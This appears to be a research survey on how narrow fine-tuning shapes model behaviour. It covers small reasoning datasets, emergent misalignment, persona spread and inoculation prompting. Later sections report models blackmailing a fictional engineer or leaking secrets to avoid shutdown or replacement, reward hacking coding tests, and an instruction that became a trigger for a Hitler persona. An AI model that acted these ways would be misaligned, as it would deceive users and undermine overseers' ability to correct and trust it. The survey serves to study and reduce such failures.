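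Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training on how to behave mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to people. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that success with a few examples doesn't show how much of this later training is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis defines terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" too vaguely to settle the argument.

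Two groups then applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long reasoning. They stopped at 1,000 questions, which included 384 taken without further filtering from sources they trusted.

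They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set and on several alternatives. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition, MATH500 contains competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA has PhD-level science questions.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random questions | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
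| The selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The model trained on the selected set did about as well as the one trained on the full set, and its training took 7 GPU hours instead of 394. But the AIME test has only 30 problems, and the model trained on the selected set solved just four more than the one trained on the random set and one fewer than the one trained on the full set. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the selected and full sets runs from 13 percentage points in favour of the selected set to 20 in favour of the full set.

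Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817. They discarded problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often. They also balanced the subjects and chose solutions that explained the difficult steps and included checks of the results.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
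|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| 100,000 problems from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| 114,000 problems from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| The selected 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

These sets differ in their problems, in who wrote the solutions and in how detailed the solutions are, so the table doesn't show that a smaller set is better in itself. Ye and colleagues also ran two experiments that are more informative. In the first, they trained the model on different solutions to the same 500 problems, and the best solutions led to AIME scores about 15 percentage points higher than the worst. In the second, they compared three sets of 500 problems of increasing difficulty, all with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The hardest set gave the best results on both tests.

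Harder problems also had longer solutions, so the effects of difficulty and length can't be separated. Muennighoff and colleagues can't separate them either, because they favoured questions with long reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that length matters more.

Repetition may be another reason why small sets do well. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of training updates, many passes over a small set of long solutions work much better than fewer passes over a larger set, though nobody yet has a good explanation for this. A fair test of a selection method therefore has to compare sets of the same size and repeat them equally often.

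### When more examples help

Small sets do less well on the hardest problems. Dohmatob and colleagues cite these results for the hardest AIME questions, from models that started with the same Qwen model:

| Training examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 114,000 | 47.9% |
| 1 million | 64.9% |

More data generally helped, although 10,000 examples did better than 114,000 from another collection. Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to argue that the Qwen model labels most problems well, so a few hard examples are enough, but labels the hardest ones poorly, so those call for more data. Their explanation doesn't fit the s1 experiment well, because a Gemini model wrote the solutions there, not the Qwen model that learned from them.

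They also cite AIME scores of 56.7% for training on the 1,000 examples in s1 and 53.3% for training on all 59,000, as evidence that a smaller training set can work better. But the 56.7% score came from a test in which Muennighoff and colleagues made the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. In their direct comparison of the two sets, the model trained on the smaller one scored 50.0%.

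### What the small sets taught

The s1 examples can't have worked mainly by teaching correct answers, because an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of them to be correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. They think the model had already learned to reason during its initial training and that the examples activated this ability. This resembles what Min and others found, that random labels in a prompt often do little harm when a model already knows the task.

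To test how much earlier training matters, Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on their 817 examples. The older model had previously been trained on a smaller amount of good mathematical text. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. A small set may therefore be enough to select a way of working that a model already knows, but not to supply knowledge it lacks.

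The model also seems to have learned something more general than how to solve the kinds of problem in its training set. None of the LIMO problems were in Chinese, yet the model's score on a Chinese graduate entrance exam in mathematics rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. Its score on GPQA rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. Other narrow training sets can lead a model to generalize unwanted traits just as widely.

But these scores don't show which rule the model learned. Ye and colleagues had removed the easy problems, so their demonstrations fit both "reason at length when a problem is difficult" and "always reason at length". A model could follow either rule and get the same accuracy. To distinguish the two rules, a developer could add easy problems with short solutions to the demonstrations, then measure how long the model's answers to new easy questions are.

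## How narrow training examples change a model's general behaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training examples contained none of this. The researchers used the name "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general.

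The training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The users asked for ordinary programs, and the assistant gave them vulnerable ones without a warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 65% of answers to questions that resembled coding tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was also strong in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

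Betley and others also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned.

### What the request explains

The insecure code was the same in the class version, so the code alone can't have caused the effect. Betley and others suggested that an assistant who writes insecure code for a security teacher is only doing what she asked, so malice isn't needed to explain the code.

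Bayes' rule supports this reasoning. Suppose a learner starts with odds of a million to one that the assistant in the examples is helpful rather than malicious. A helpful assistant leaves a security flaw in one ordinary program in twenty, and a malicious one does so in nineteen out of twenty. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of malice by 19, so five of them make malice more likely than not. But if the users ask for insecure code, both assistants supply it, so the odds stay at a million to one however many examples there are.

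But a third rule, to write insecure code and behave properly otherwise, fits the original examples equally well. None of the examples contradicts it, because every request was about code. Something other than the examples must therefore favour the broader rule, and Dubiński and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning produces the broader rule by default.

For GPT-4.1, the class requests used as a control partly confined the misalignment to similar conversations instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on these requests and then put ordinary questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never when it got the questions alone. Models trained on secure code almost never gave such answers in either case. GPT-4o trained on the class requests hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

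### What kind of assistant would say this

Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

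Wang and colleagues think the model already has a representation of malicious characters from its initial training on text, and that training on the incorrect answers makes this representation more active. They split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million components and looked for ones that became stronger after the fine-tuning. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers, so the component helps to cause the behaviour.

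Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, which wrote its own answers and received only a score. It too became misaligned when the score rewarded incorrect answers. The earlier models might have copied traces of malice from the wording of their training answers, which another model had written on instruction, but o3-mini had no such answers to copy. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

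The examples don't have to be harmful. In December 2025, Betley and others reported training a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. Models trained on modern bird names did not do this, so the effect came from the age of the names rather than the subject of birds. Someone from the nineteenth century would be much more likely than a modern speaker to use the old names consistently. Here too, a narrower rule ("use old names for birds") fits every example.

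Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model became misaligned after training on examples that expressed unusual preferences in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular preferences had no such effect. It is less obvious here which character the model inferred, because liking bad recorder music is little evidence of malice.

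### How far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relation between how often a model shows a trait in the field it was trained on and how often it shows that trait in other fields. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, some on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and others on sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user too readily. They tested each model in other fields, such as cooking and home repairs.

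If p_in is the rate in the training field and p_out the rate in another field, then approximately:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. The constants α and β depend on the two fields. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the home-repair rate would be 62%, and if the medical rate were 98%, the home-repair rate would be 86%.

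Different models fell close to the same line for a given pair of fields. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along the line. Gentler training therefore reduces spread mainly because the model learns less of the behaviour.

The line is less reliable for a model whose results were not used to fit it. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from those of the other four, the predictions typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. Unsafe advice carried over from sports to medicine much less in OLMo-3-7B than in the other models.

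Restricting which parts of the network could change did alter the slope. A network processes text in a series of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of fields. The same demonstrations can therefore teach a broader or narrower rule depending on which layers are trained. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and models were about as sycophantic in new fields as in the one they were trained on.

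### When the context becomes part of the rule

Training examples can show when a trait should not apply. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The safe recipes rule out "poison every dish". After training, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had learned to misbehave under a condition, though a broader one than "when the recipe contains fish".

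They found the same pattern when they added ordinary helpful conversations to the insecure code:

| GPT-4o's training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | almost none | 0.41% |

The coding cue in the last two rows was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment completely, but had not tested the model with cues like this one. A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with her training data would have trouble guessing which cue to test.

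Often one feature of the context never varies at all. Developers usually train a model with the same system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The examples then fit both "always do this" and "do this under these instructions". Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested which rule models learn. They trained two small models on four behaviours, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they calculated:

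narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with no system prompt. The larger the change, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that models have a default character that influences their behaviour under every prompt. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" alters that default, so the behaviour spreads widely, whereas training under the prompt for an unusual character mostly alters that character.

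An intervention gives stronger evidence for this than the correlation does. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. They then used that prompt while teaching it to reward hack, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The model's narrowness was about zero, compared with 18.5 percentage points without the first step.

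The finding also suggests a way to limit the spread of a trained behaviour to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever its answers without a system prompt differed from its original ones. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B trained with the helpful-assistant prompt mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. With the penalty, it mentioned them in 61% of its answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under others.

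### Asking for the unwanted trait

The class requests prevented most of the misalignment by giving the model another explanation for the insecure code. In inoculation prompting, the developer deliberately provides such an explanation by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer then trains the model on the unchanged answers and removes the instruction before using the model.

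Tan and colleagues trained models on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training did less to change its usual language.

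They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the odd tastes. Misaligned answers became much rarer in all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to confounded examples. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using a set in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored lower. The test set reversed this pattern. Models trained with an instruction that stated the pattern did much better on the test than models trained without it, and the best instruction recovered most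 of the accuracy lost by training on the confounded set. The developer needed to know what the confound was but didn't need any disambiguating examples.

Choosing the wording of the instruction is difficult. Wichers and colleagues recommend instructions that strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training, since these usually work best. But in a test on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well and became much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond". Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave on request.

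More seriously, the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used a training set from the work on bird names, with 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for these answers all ask for an unusual answer format, unlike the set's 3,000 ordinary examples. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine out of ten models. But when the researchers put the instruction back, those nine said they were Hitler nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had this effect.

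We would expect this if inoculation adds another confounded feature. The instruction accompanied the trait in every example, so the model could learn to show the trait whenever a prompt contained a similar instruction. The training examples didn't establish how similar the wording had to be.

Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training Claude and found that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. The model in that case learned by reinforcement from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning, and both may help. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the original instruction later triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself and 21.6% if another model had. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that hadn't reasoned first,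 and 3.1% after training on answers that included their reasoning. Removing the reasoning from those same answers raised the rate only to 6.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on DeepSeek seeing the reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues had less success with inoculation in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B cheated on 42–55% of coding problems after ordinary training, depending on the system prompt, and on 23–45% after inoculation. Their own penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in correct solutions.

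### Demonstrations that include reasons

An instruction that explains the bad conduct in training examples can keep a model from adopting it generally. Including reasons for good conduct may help the model adopt that conduct more widely. Anthropic tested this after finding that Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always refused to do wrong. The model's average rate of misconduct, across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

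They then generated new answers with extra instructions about honesty, rules and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still refused every time, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on these answers brought the rate down to about 3%. Refusals alone are consistent with many rules, including "decline in situations that look like this test", whereas a stated reason also applies to situations that look different.

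In another set, users described their own ethical problems, and the assistant, which faced no dilemma itself, gave them careful advice based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. With about 3 million tokens (pieces of words), this set worked as well as one 28 times its size made up of refusals with reasons, and the model also did better on a broader test of misconduct. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the principles more closely. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

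These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways, such as making them more cautious. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Reasons can also come before the demonstrations, as they did in the cheese experiment. Li and colleagues used the same approach on agents that could harm people or leak secrets to avoid replacement. Their demonstrations were simple conversations, which either included reasoning or did not. The table shows the average rate of misconduct:

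| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

With many more demonstrations, up to 80,000, reading the documents first no longer gave Qwen3-32B an advantage, provided the demonstrations included reasoning. Both methods then brought misconduct close to zero, so the test could no longer measure a difference between them.

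Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding five rules, explaining them and adding detailed sub-rules, using documents of the same length. Both reduced misconduct. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm, and explanations reduced this more than sub-rules did. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.
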